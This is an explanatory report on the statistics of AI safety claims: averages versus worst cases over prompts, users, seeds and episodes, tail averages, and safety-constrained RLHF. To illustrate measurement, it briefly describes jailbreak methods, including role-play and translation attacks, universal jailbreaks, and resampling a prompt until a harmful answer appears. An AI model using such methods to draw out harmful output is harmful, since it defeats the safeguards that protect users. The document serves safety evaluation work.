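# Averages and worst cases in AI safety claims: inputs, users, environments, seeds and episodes

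## The parts of a safety claim: inputs, users, environments, seeds and episodes

A safety claim about an AI system summarizes many possible outcomes in a number or a short sentence. Developers test a model before release, count how often it does something harmful, and publish the count. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), every major AI laboratory now does this, and regulators have begun to rely on the results. A typical claim, invented here, might be "the assistant gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations."

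That claim leaves out a lot, though it sounds precise. It doesn't specify whose conversations the testers counted, or whether the one bad answer in a thousand could reach anyone or keeps reaching the same few people. It also omits what the assistant could do besides talk, whether the same question would get the same answer if asked again, and how many conversations the assistant will have in a year. The figure is presumably an average, but the claim doesn't specify what was averaged.

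One way to keep track of the gaps is to write harm as a function:

L(input, user, environment, seed, episode)

L is the amount of harm that results from a particular combination of user, request, setting, random seed and occasion. In the simplest version, L is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. L can also reflect severity, so that a rude reply counts for less than a dangerous medical dose. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, and that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

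### The five axes

Inputs, users, environments, seeds and episodes are each an axis, something that can vary while the claim stays the same. Generalizability theory, a body of statistics for judging test scores, calls the conditions of a test that can vary "facets". *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to argue that a benchmark score is reliable only for a stated purpose and over a stated range of conditions, and that the same score may be useless for another purpose.

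The input is the request. One person asks, "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" Another types, "head still killing me, ok to take a couple more?" Both want to know the same thing, but a model may handle the textbook wording well and the casual wording badly.

The same answer can be harmless to one user and harmful to another. A suggestion to borrow heavily and start a business may be reasonable for someone with savings and ruinous for someone without. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a seven-point scale for likelihood of harm, on which advice to take on major debt gets the top score when the user has no income. Advice to a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone also scores seven.

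The environment is the setting in which the system acts, including its tools, its data and any physical conditions. For a self-driving car, it includes the road surface and the weather. The same mistake can do more harm in one environment than in another. If an assistant told to clear out old files deletes the wrong ones, it does no harm when the folder is a copy, but it could destroy ten years of family photographs when the folder holds the only copies.

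Randomness enters through two kinds of seed, the sampling seed and the training seed. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so a person who asks the same question twice may get a careful answer and then a careless one. The sampling seed fixes these random choices, and a user who presses "regenerate" draws a new one but keeps the same model. Training also involves chance, so an engineer who trains two models on the same data with the same recipe, changing only the training seed, gets two different models.

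An episode is one complete use of the system, such as a conversation, an agent's task or a drive. A commuter who drives to work on 225 mornings a year goes through 225 episodes, and cares more about the risk over the whole year than the risk on any one morning. Conditions can also change between episodes, for example when a software update arrives overnight.

### Summary rules

Someone has to choose a rule for summarizing all the values of L as a single number. Robotics has the same problem. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) defines a "risk metric" as any mapping from a random cost to a real number, and most of the rules that matter for AI safety claims fit that definition.

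The mean weights the harm in each case x by the probability p(x) of that case, and adds up:

mean = Σ p(x) · L(x)

The maximum ignores probabilities and takes the largest harm over a set S of cases:

worst case = max L(x), for x in S

A quantile marks a threshold that harm seldom exceeds. For a small fraction α, it is the smallest value z for which the chance of harm above z is at most α:

quantile = min { z : P(L > z) ≤ α }

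With α at 5%, this is the 95th percentile, which finance calls Value at Risk, or VaR. As Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall*, VaR is the smallest loss among the worst 5% of cases and doesn't measure how bad the rest of them are. A portfolio that risks ruin can therefore have the same VaR as one that risks only a modest loss.

The tail average fixes this by taking the mean harm within the worst fraction α of cases. It is usually called Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), though Acerbi and Tasche call it expected shortfall. For α = 5%, calculating it on a sample means sorting the cases by harm and averaging the worst 5%. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee changed its guidelines for banks to replace VaR with CVaR.

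There is a trap in the formula, and pass-or-fail safety data falls straight into it. A common shortcut defines the tail average as the mean of all cases at or above the quantile. Try that on the invented claim. Since 99.9% of conversations are harmless, the 95th percentile of harm is zero, every conversation is "at or above" zero, and the shortcut hands back the plain mean of 0.1%. The right answer comes from counting. Among 100,000 conversations the worst 5% are 5,000 conversations, which include all 100 failures, so the tail average is 2%. A formula that handles such lumpy data appears in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which credits it to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

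tail average = min over t of { t + mean of max(L − t, 0) / α }

Here t is a trial threshold, and the second term is the average amount by which harm exceeds t, multiplied by 1/α. For the invented claim, the minimum is at t = 0, where the value is 0.001 / 0.05, the same 2%.

When α is 100%, the tail average includes every case and equals the mean. As α shrinks toward zero, it approaches the maximum, which is the single worst case.

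The remaining rule is the chance of at least one failure in k tries. If every try fails with the same probability p, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.1% and k = 100, that comes to about 9.5%. The formula depends on both conditions and can be badly wrong if the failures cluster.

### A mean needs a distribution and a maximum needs a set

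Each of these formulas has a missing part that someone must specify before it can be computed. For the mean, that part is p(x), which lists how common each case is.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of medical questions and 0.1% of cooking questions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a harm rate of about 5%. In a recipe app where one question in a thousand is medical, the same model's rate is about 0.11%. In a clinic's help line where four questions in five are medical, it is about 8%. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", and adjusting it for how common each kind of request is in real use. Kaur goes further and argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model at all. It also depends on how the testers drew out the behaviour, how they scored it, what attacker they assumed and how they sampled.

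A claim about the maximum must specify the set S. "The worst case is acceptable" could refer to the worst of 500 prompts in a file, the worst prompt that a professional attacker finds in a week, or the worst string of characters that anyone could ever type. Enlarging the set can never lower the maximum, so a developer who wants a reassuring worst case can always get one by keeping the set small. But a set without limits will usually contain something terrible, and the claim then fails for every system worth using. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a passenger would take little comfort from hearing that a car doesn't crash on average, but that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

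The two rules also require different kinds of testing. To find a maximum, a tester searches for bad cases, but estimating a mean requires sampling cases in proportion to how often they occur. A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists but doesn't measure its frequency. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers testing methods for machines such as aircraft and cars, treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks.

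### One average, three situations

Suppose the invented claim is about an assistant with 1,000 users, each of whom has 100 conversations with it. Exactly 100 of these 100,000 conversations go wrong. The users' requests come in 1,000 phrasings, and each phrasing appears in 100 conversations, so we can compare wordings as well as users.

The 100 failures might happen to 100 different users, each using a different phrasing. They might all happen to one user, whose conversations all fail whatever the phrasing. Or they might all come from one phrasing that fails every time and that 100 different users each use once.

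| Where the failures fall | Mean over all conversations | Worst user | Worst phrasing | Average over the worst 5% of users | Users with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| All on one user | 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| All from one phrasing | 0.1% | 1% | 100% | 1% | 10% |

The mean is 100 divided by 100,000, or 0.1%, in every row. The worst-user figure is found by calculating each user's failure rate and then taking the highest; reversing those steps could give a different number. When the failures are scattered across users, the worst user's rate is 1 conversation in 100. When they all fall on one user, it is 100 in 100, so the product fails that person every time even though the mean failure rate is still 0.1%.

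Other rules do worse than the mean here because they make concentrated harm look like an improvement. The 95th-percentile user has a failure rate of 1% when the failures are scattered and 0% when they all hit one person. The share of users with at least one failure likewise falls from 10% to 0.1%. The tail average does rise when the failures are concentrated, but only to 2%, although one user has a failure rate of 100%. Averaging over only the worst 1% of users, who number ten, gives 10%.

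The scattered failures and the single bad phrasing have the same values in every column about users, so sorting the records by person would not distinguish them. Only sorting by wording reveals the phrasing that always fails. This matters because anyone who learns that phrasing can produce the harm at will, and the 0.1% would then reflect only how rarely people had happened to use it so far.

### What the number is an estimate of

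Everything in that example was known exactly, but real testers see only a sample, so they need to distinguish the estimand from the estimate. The estimand is the exact quantity the tester wants to know, such as the mean harm over all conversations next year. The estimate is the figure the test produced. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate the distinction with a medical trial. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part, because the two rates estimate different things. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, draw on guidelines for clinical trials to recommend that testers write down the population, how the data will be gathered and handled,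 the measurement, and the method of aggregation before testing. The 0.1% claim includes only a loose description of the measurement and omits the other three.

Even a simple average over a test set can estimate two different quantities. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of questions that the list resembles, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. The second estimate is more uncertain because a different draw of questions could have given a different score, as NIST explains in its announcement, *New Report*.

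Worst cases are even harder to estimate, and the error can run in either direction. If every conversation carries the same independent 0.1% risk of failure, the true rate for the worst-off user is also 0.1%. But in the records of 1,000 users with 100 conversations each, about five users would have two or more failures by luck alone, so the worst observed rate would be 2% or higher, at least twenty times the true rate. With requests, testers more often underestimate the worst case. A tester who has tried 1,000 phrasings hasn't measured the next one, which may fail every time.

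## Why the order of averaging and taking the worst case matters

Most safety claims use more than one summary rule. For example, a developer who tries several attacks on many requests has to average over the requests and find the worst attack, and the result depends on which step comes first.

Suppose testers try two attacks on two prompts, one asking for a phishing email and one asking for a lock-picking guide. The role-play attack puts the request in a story and gets the model to write the email but not the guide. The translation attack puts the request into another language and gets the guide but not the email. In the table, 1 means the attack worked.

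| | Role-play | Translation | Worst attack for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lock picking | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A tester who averages over prompts first finds that each attack works on half of them, so the worst attack scores 0.5. A tester who first finds the worst attack for each prompt and then averages gets 1, because every prompt has an attack that works on it.

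The second procedure can never give the lower number. Write L(x, a) for the harm when attack a meets prompt x, and E_x for the mean over prompts. Then

max_a E_x L(x, a) ≤ E_x max_a L(x, a)

On each prompt, any given attack does no more harm than the worst attack for that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps that ordering, so the attack's mean harm is at most the mean of the per-prompt worst cases. This holds for every attack, including the one with the highest mean harm. That highest mean equals the mean of the per-prompt worst cases only if a single attack is the worst, or tied for worst, on every prompt. Otherwise the gap can be large. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 attacks, where each attack breaks only one prompt and no two break the same one, the highest mean for any attack is 0.1%, while the mean of the per-prompt worst cases is 100%.

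In words, the difference is between "some attack works on every request" and "every request has some attack that works on it". The first statement implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. Every room in a hotel has a key, and there may still be no master key. (Researchers call the master key a universal jailbreak.)

The order also reflects an assumption about what the attacker knows. Taking the maximum last assumes that the attacker must choose an attack before seeing the request, such as someone who copies a trick from a forum and pastes it in front of whatever they want to ask. If the attacker can tailor the attack to each request, the maximum comes first. A report could call either figure the "worst-case attack success rate", although in the small example taking the maximum first gives a figure twice as high.

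Taking the worst case before averaging can also mislead. Take the assistant with 1,000 users and 100 scattered failures, whose worst user had a failure rate of 1%. Suppose one user's failure came in their first conversation, another's in their second, and so on up to the hundredth. Someone who picks the worst user separately for each conversation number, and then averages, gets a failure rate of 100%, which is far higher than any user experienced.

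### Repeating a prompt

Repetition also involves a maximum. When harm is either 0 or 1, "at least one of k tries failed" means that the maximum harm over the k tries is 1. The formula for that chance, 1 − (1 − p)^k, uses a single failure probability p. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula need not hold across requests of differing difficulty.

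The reason is the shape of the curve. Call the formula f(p). Its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which shrinks as p grows whenever k is more than 1, so the curve is concave: it rises steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line between two points on such a curve never passes above it. Averaging f over prompts with different values of p therefore gives at most the value of f at the average p, a fact known as Jensen's inequality:

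E_x [1 − (1 − p_x)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − E_x p_x)^k

Two hypothetical models show how much the order can matter. The even model has a 0.01 probability of failing each time it is given any prompt. The patchy model always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Averaged over prompts, both models fail 1% of the time on a single try.

| | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts broken after 1 try each | 1% | 1% |
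| After 10 tries each | 9.6% | 1% |
| After 100 tries each | 63% | 1% |
| After 1,000 tries each | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Failure rate of the worst prompt, per try | 1% | 100% |

The patchy model is much safer when measured by the share of prompts broken after 100 tries, but the even model is safer by a still wider margin when measured by the failure rate of the worst prompt. An attacker who wants one particular output and is willing to keep asking would do better against the even model, since 99% of the patchy model's prompts never fail. An attacker who already knows which prompts fail would prefer the patchy model, because those prompts produce the harm on the first try every time, while the even model takes 100 tries on average.

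A tester who tries 1,000 prompts once each will see about ten failures from either model, so a single pass can't tell the two apart. Retrying only those ten prompts can, because the patchy model will fail on all ten again and the even model will usually fail on none.

The gap between the two models also depends on repeating the same prompt. If each try uses a new prompt drawn at random, each try has the average 1% chance of failing, and both models have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. "100 tries" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says whether the prompt changed. Similarly, when many copies of one model face the same situation, their failures may not be independent.

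Real models fall somewhere between even and patchy, and changing a model's settings can shift where it falls. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models at a range of temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). The attack success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, yet the share of prompts broken at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made the models less likely to fail on many prompts but raised the chance of failure on others slightly above zero. This spread failures more evenly across prompts, so repeated tries broke more of them.

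Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how the effect of further tries depends on the spread of p. For one prompt, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. The average over prompts can shrink far more slowly, because prompts with tiny values of p are likely to remain unbroken after many tries. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k tries fail is 1/(k + 1), so about 1% of prompts are still unbroken after 100 tries. If every prompt had p = 0.5, which gives the same mean, that chance would be below one in 10^30. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average falls roughly as k^(−b), for some positive b, if the density of prompts near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, they proved the converse too.

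A ranking of attacks based on one try may change when the attacks are repeated. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured an attack that was less successful than another at one try but more successful by the fifteenth.

Concavity also makes predictions too low when testers have to estimate p. Suppose a tester tries each of the even model's prompts 100 times and puts the observed failure rates into the formula to predict the result of 1,000 tries. About 37% of the prompts will show no failures in 100 tries, so the tester will enter p = 0 for them, which predicts that they never fail. The overall prediction will be 63%, but the true figure is over 99.99%. Feng and colleagues tested this method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Its predictions were too low for 11 of them and matched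 the actual result for the other, with an average error of about 12 percentage points.

### Tail averages over users and over conversations

The order also matters for tail averages. An analyst can calculate each user's mean harm and then average over the worst 5% of users, or pool all users' conversations and average over the worst 5% of conversations. If every user has the same number of conversations, the per-user figure can't exceed the pooled one.

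The worst 5% of all conversations are, on average, at least as bad as the conversations of the worst 5% of users. If 1,000 users have 100 conversations each, the worst 5% of users are 50 people with 5,000 conversations in total. The pooled calculation averages the worst 5,000 of all 100,000 conversations, whichever users they come from. No other set of 5,000, including the conversations of those 50 users, can have a worse average.

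The same result follows from the formula for the tail average, min over t of { t + mean of max(L − t, 0) / α }. Let m be one user's mean harm. For any threshold t,

max(m − t, 0) ≤ that user's mean of max(L − t, 0)

because conversations below the threshold pull down m, whereas on the right they count as zero. Averaging over users, dividing by α and adding t preserves the inequality for every t, and therefore for the minimum.

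The pooled figure is therefore an upper limit on the per-user one, but it can't show whether any particular user is at risk. In the 100-failure example, the pooled figure is 2% however the failures are spread across users. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, explain the gap between the two figures as the difference between observed loss and expected loss. The worst conversations in a pool include some that went badly by chance. Averaging within each user removes some of this chance variation, but it requires several observations per user. When each user appears only once, analysts need a further assumption, and Duchi and colleagues assume that similar users have similar expected losses.

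Mathematicians call a risk measure "dilatation monotone" if averaging within groups never raises it. *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) defines this property in general form. Quantiles do not have it. For example, when the 100 failures are scattered, averaging within users raises the 95th percentile from zero to 1%.

The condition that users have equal numbers of conversations also matters. Suppose 50 people have one conversation each, which fails, and 950 others have 1,000 harmless conversations each. If each person counts equally, mean harm is 100% for the worst 5% of users but about 0.1% for the worst 5% of conversations. The inequality returns only if the analyst weights people by how much they use the product, which would give those 50 people almost no weight.

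### Yao's principle

Computer scientists who study the running time of algorithms have long had to combine worst cases with averages, and they choose the order deliberately. Andrew Yao's minimax principle, published in 1977, concerns randomized algorithms, which make random choices as they run.

An algorithm searches ten boxes, one at a time, for a prize hidden in one of them. If it always opens them in the same order, it opens all ten when the prize is in the last box. If it shuffles the order at random, it opens 5.5 boxes on average wherever the prize is, so the average over shuffles is 5.5 even for the worst prize location.

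No randomized algorithm can improve on an average of 5.5 boxes for the worst hiding place. Yao's method proves this by hiding the prize at random. Any fixed order then opens at least 5.5 boxes on average. A randomized algorithm picks among fixed orders by chance, so it also opens at least 5.5 on average. Its average for the worst hiding place can't be lower than its average over all hiding places, so that is at least 5.5 too.

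The full principle is an equality:

min_R max_x E[cost(R, x)] = max_μ min_D E_{x∼μ}[cost(D, x)]

On the left, R is a randomized algorithm run on its worst input x, and on the right, D is a deterministic algorithm run on inputs drawn from the hardest distribution μ. The box argument shows only that the left side is at least as large as the right. The University of Waterloo's course notes *Minimax Principle* call this the easy direction and point out that the equality fails in some models of computation.

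A bound on the left-hand side holds for every input, so it doesn't depend on knowing which inputs are common. It doesn't cover each individual run, however, and the shuffling algorithm still opens all ten boxes one time in ten. The bound also requires the opponent to choose the input before the algorithm makes its random choices. If the person hiding the prize could see the shuffled order first, they would always put the prize in the last box, and the algorithm would always open all ten. The average of 5.5 boxes without that knowledge and the 10 boxes with it are the two sides of the max-mean inequality.

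A language model's sampling seed corresponds to the coin flips in a randomized algorithm. The failure rate on the worst prompt, averaged over seeds, is the chance that someone who sends that prompt once gets a failure. Someone who presses "regenerate" until a harmful answer appears is choosing the seed as well as the prompt, so a low average over seeds offers little protection against them.

The hardest distribution in Yao's principle need not resemble ordinary use, and it can change with the standard of success. Ben-David and Blais (2020) note in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* that inputs which make a problem hard to solve reliably may make it trivial to do slightly better than guessing. They prove that for yes-or-no problems, under many measures of complexity, some distribution is hard at every error level at once. A tester who builds a test set to be hard at one pass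 mark has no such guarantee that it will be hard at another.

### Smoothed analysis

Smoothed analysis averages over small random changes to the input, rather than over the algorithm's own coin flips as in Yao's principle. It was first applied to the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 for problems such as choosing how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. The limits define a many-sided shape, and the method moves along its edges from one corner to a better one until it can't improve. The method is fast in practice, but theorists had built inputs on which it takes exponentially many steps. Results about random inputs didn't convincingly explain its speed either, because real problems don't look random.

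Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, put a small average inside the maximum. If C(x) is the running time on input x, the three measures are

worst case = max_x C(x)

average case = E_{x∼μ} C(x)

smoothed = max_x E_g C(x + σ‖x‖g)

Here g is random noise from a bell curve, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and σ sets the strength of the noise relative to that size. An adversary picks the input, and then the noise shifts it. As σ approaches zero, the smoothed measure becomes the worst case, and when σ is so large that the original input barely matters, it becomes an average case. Spielman and Teng's later survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, describes the smoothed measure as the highest peak in a plot of running times after the plot is blurred.

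In a toy example, 1,000 inputs are arranged in a ring. One takes 1,000 steps and the rest take one step each, so the worst case is 1,000 and the average is about 2. Noise moves any input to one of 11 positions with equal chance: its own, or one of the five on either side. If an adversary chooses the input before the noise is drawn, the highest expected number of steps, called the smoothed number here, is (1,000 + 10)/11, or about 92. If 11 neighbouring inputs are slow, the average rises only to about 12, but the smoothed number is 1,000, because an input in the middle of the slow stretch stays within it wherever the noise moves it. Smoothing therefore discounts isolated bad inputs but not bad regions. The order also matters, because an adversary who sees the noise before choosing the input can always land on a single slow input, which brings the expected number of steps back to 1,000.

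Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ, where σ measures the strength of the noise. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced the bound to the order of σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) steps, for d variables and n constraints. Making the noise 100 times weaker therefore raises the bound only tenfold. They also showed that no simplex method can have a much better dependence on σ.

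The smoothed guarantee can't become a worst-case one. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners of a polytope. OpenAI disproved it in November 2026. Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) covers the disproof among several AI results on linear programming. Because the simplex method moves along edges, the disproof means that no rule for choosing the next corner can guarantee a short walk from every starting point.

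A smoothed safety claim would be that, for every prompt, the average harm over slight rewordings is low. That would be useful for accidental users, who are unlikely to hit one exact bad wording. It would not rule out harm from an attacker who copies the bad wording from a website, because the model would receive that exact wording.

The claim also depends on whether the noise is realistic. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, argue that for the simplex method it often isn't. In most practical problems fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but bell-curve noise makes every entry non-zero. Restricting the noise to the non-zero entries doesn't help, because the method still takes exponential time on one classic bad input under a standard rule for choosing corners. In one real problem, independent random changes of 0.1% to the less tidy-looking coefficients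 made the original solution violate a constraint by 150% on average, probably because the coefficients were related to one another in ways that the noise destroyed. Rewording has a similar problem. Random typing errors in a medical question are realistic noise, but an error that changes 5 mg to 50 mg makes it a different question with a different safe answer.

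## Requests: the average prompt and the worst prompt

Developers choose a summary rule over requests during training, before anyone tests the finished model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so in *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model R to score helpfulness and a separate cost model C to score harm. C gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones.

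Their first formula required every answer to be harmless:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the model might give

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the mean cost over prompts and answers:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The setting d makes the limit stricter as it rises.

Suppose a model's answers to three prompts have costs of −3, −3 and +2. The mean is about −1.33, so the model passes when d is 0 or 1, even though one of the three answers is harmful. It fails when d is 2, but training could then make it pass by lowering the costs of the two harmless answers to −5 each. This would bring the mean down to about −2.67 and leave the harmful answer unchanged.

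Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation": extra caution towards one person pays for harm to another. The harm function L from the start of this report doesn't allow it, because L is never below zero and a mean of zero therefore requires every case to be harmless. Rectified Policy Optimization gives the cost model the same property by replacing each negative cost with zero before averaging:

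penalty = λ · E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

For the three answers, the mean inside the penalty is 2/3, and only a change to the third answer can reduce it. The mean reaches zero only when the model never gives an answer with a positive cost, the condition Dai and colleagues started from. During training, the method splits each batch of answers into those the cost model scores as safe and the rest. It optimizes the safe answers for helpfulness alone and trades helpfulness against cost for the others. The weight λ grows as long as unsafe answers keep appearing, up to a cap.

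Peng and colleagues compared the two constraints on two small models.

| Model | Training | Mean cost | Answers scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified Policy Optimization | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
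| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified Policy Optimization | −12.43 | 91.5% |

After training with Safe RLHF, the Llama model's mean cost is well below zero, yet almost a quarter of its answers are unsafe. Another run started from a model whose mean cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF's constraint on the mean did not make this model any safer, while the rectified constraint in Rectified Policy Optimization reduced the number of unsafe answers. Average reward, which measures helpfulness, rose slightly for both models under Rectified Policy Optimization and fell under Safe RLHF.

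The percentages in the table probably overstate safety, because the cost model that scored these answers was also used in training. When GPT-4 judged answers to a different mix of prompts, the rectified Llama model still ranked above Safe RLHF, but the percentages of answers rated safe were lower, at 68.6% and 45.9%.

Rectified Policy Optimization is also not a worst-case method. Once λ reaches its cap, the penalty is an ordinary mean of harm over the training prompts, so a harmful answer to a very rare prompt adds almost nothing to it, and a prompt that never appears in training adds nothing.

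### Later constraints on cost

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also use a penalty that ignores negative values, but they apply it after averaging. Their penalty is λ · max(E[C] − limit, 0). With costs of −3, −3 and +2 and a limit of zero, the average is below the limit, so the penalty is zero. Their own cost scores range from 0 to 1, which restricts how much a very safe answer can offset an unsafe one but doesn't prevent it. They acknowledge that the method enforces safety only in expectation, and argue that enforcing it on every answer would make training brittle because training would focus on the largest violation.

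This objection has some force, because cost models make mistakes. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply is that it can't be done without a lockpick and the character should call a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored that reply as unsafe. One such error barely changes the average, but a strict constraint on every answer would force the language model to change a good reply.

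Another line of work deals with sampling error. A mean cost measured on a few thousand prompts may be lower than the true mean. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts for a final test and calculate

upper bound = sample mean + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of prompts held back, and t comes from Student's t distribution for a chosen error probability δ. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The chance that it returns a model whose true mean cost is over the limit is at most δ, provided that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed and that people's prompts after release resemble the test prompts. With δ at 10%, none of 30 trials returned an unsafe model.

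"Unsafe" there still refers to the mean. If a model's answers had harm scores of −3, −3 and +2 in equal proportions, more test prompts would only make the tester more certain that the mean is −1.33. The model would almost certainly pass, yet it would still give harmful answers a third of the time.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. It compares each quantile of the trained model's costs with the same quantile before safety training, and developers choose how much weight each quantile gets. Equal weights constrain the mean, and putting all the weight on the highest costs constrains the tail average. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the tail-average version gave safe answers 97% of the time, against 93% for Safe RLHF, as scored by the cost model. Its tail costs were better than Safe RLHF's but its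 mean cost was worse, so which model counts as safer depends on whether they are compared by tail or mean. Its answers also lost more often on helpfulness.

A tail average over answers differs from one over prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models (2026)* describes an objective that looks at the worst fraction of possible answers to each prompt. The even model from the previous section fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while the patchy model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. For the even model, the worst 5% of answers to each prompt include all the failures, so the tail average is 20% on every prompt. For the patchy model, it is 100% on the bad prompts and zero elsewhere, which averages to 1% across prompts. Averaging the failure rates of the worst 5% of prompts instead gives 1% for the even model and 20% for the patchy one. A developer who worries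 about a few prompts that reliably produce harm needs this tail average over prompts.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

The worst prompt found in a test gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst possible prompt is, and the bound can be very loose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would include about a hundred.

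*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the worst prompt from a test with no failures. It starts from each prompt's elicitation probability p(x), the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A pass-or-fail test rates two prompts as equally safe when both produce a refusal, even if one has a failure chance of 1 in 200 and the other 1 in 200 million. The elicitation probability distinguishes them and shows how close the model came to failing.

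For n prompts after release, they define three quantities:

worst-query risk = max p(x_i), over the n prompts

behaviour frequency = P( p(x) > τ ), for a chosen threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x_1)) · (1 − p(x_2)) · … · (1 − p(x_n))

The worst-query risk is the highest probability that any single prompt produces the behaviour. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a set threshold, and the aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each prompt once. These three measures can differ widely. If each of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and the behaviour frequency at a 30% threshold is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one prompt has a 50% chance and the other 999 have none, the aggregate risk is similar, at 50%, but the worst-query risk is 500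 times higher, and patching that one prompt would remove all of the risk.

To predict these quantities for a large n, Jones and colleagues need the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then in the upper tail

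log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test, sets S to 1/n, and solves for the score:

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Undoing the conversion with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast.

This simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrank from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, as prompts became ten times rarer. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent keeps shrinking by the same factor, to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and to 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, although only one of the 1,000 tested prompts was above 0.01%.

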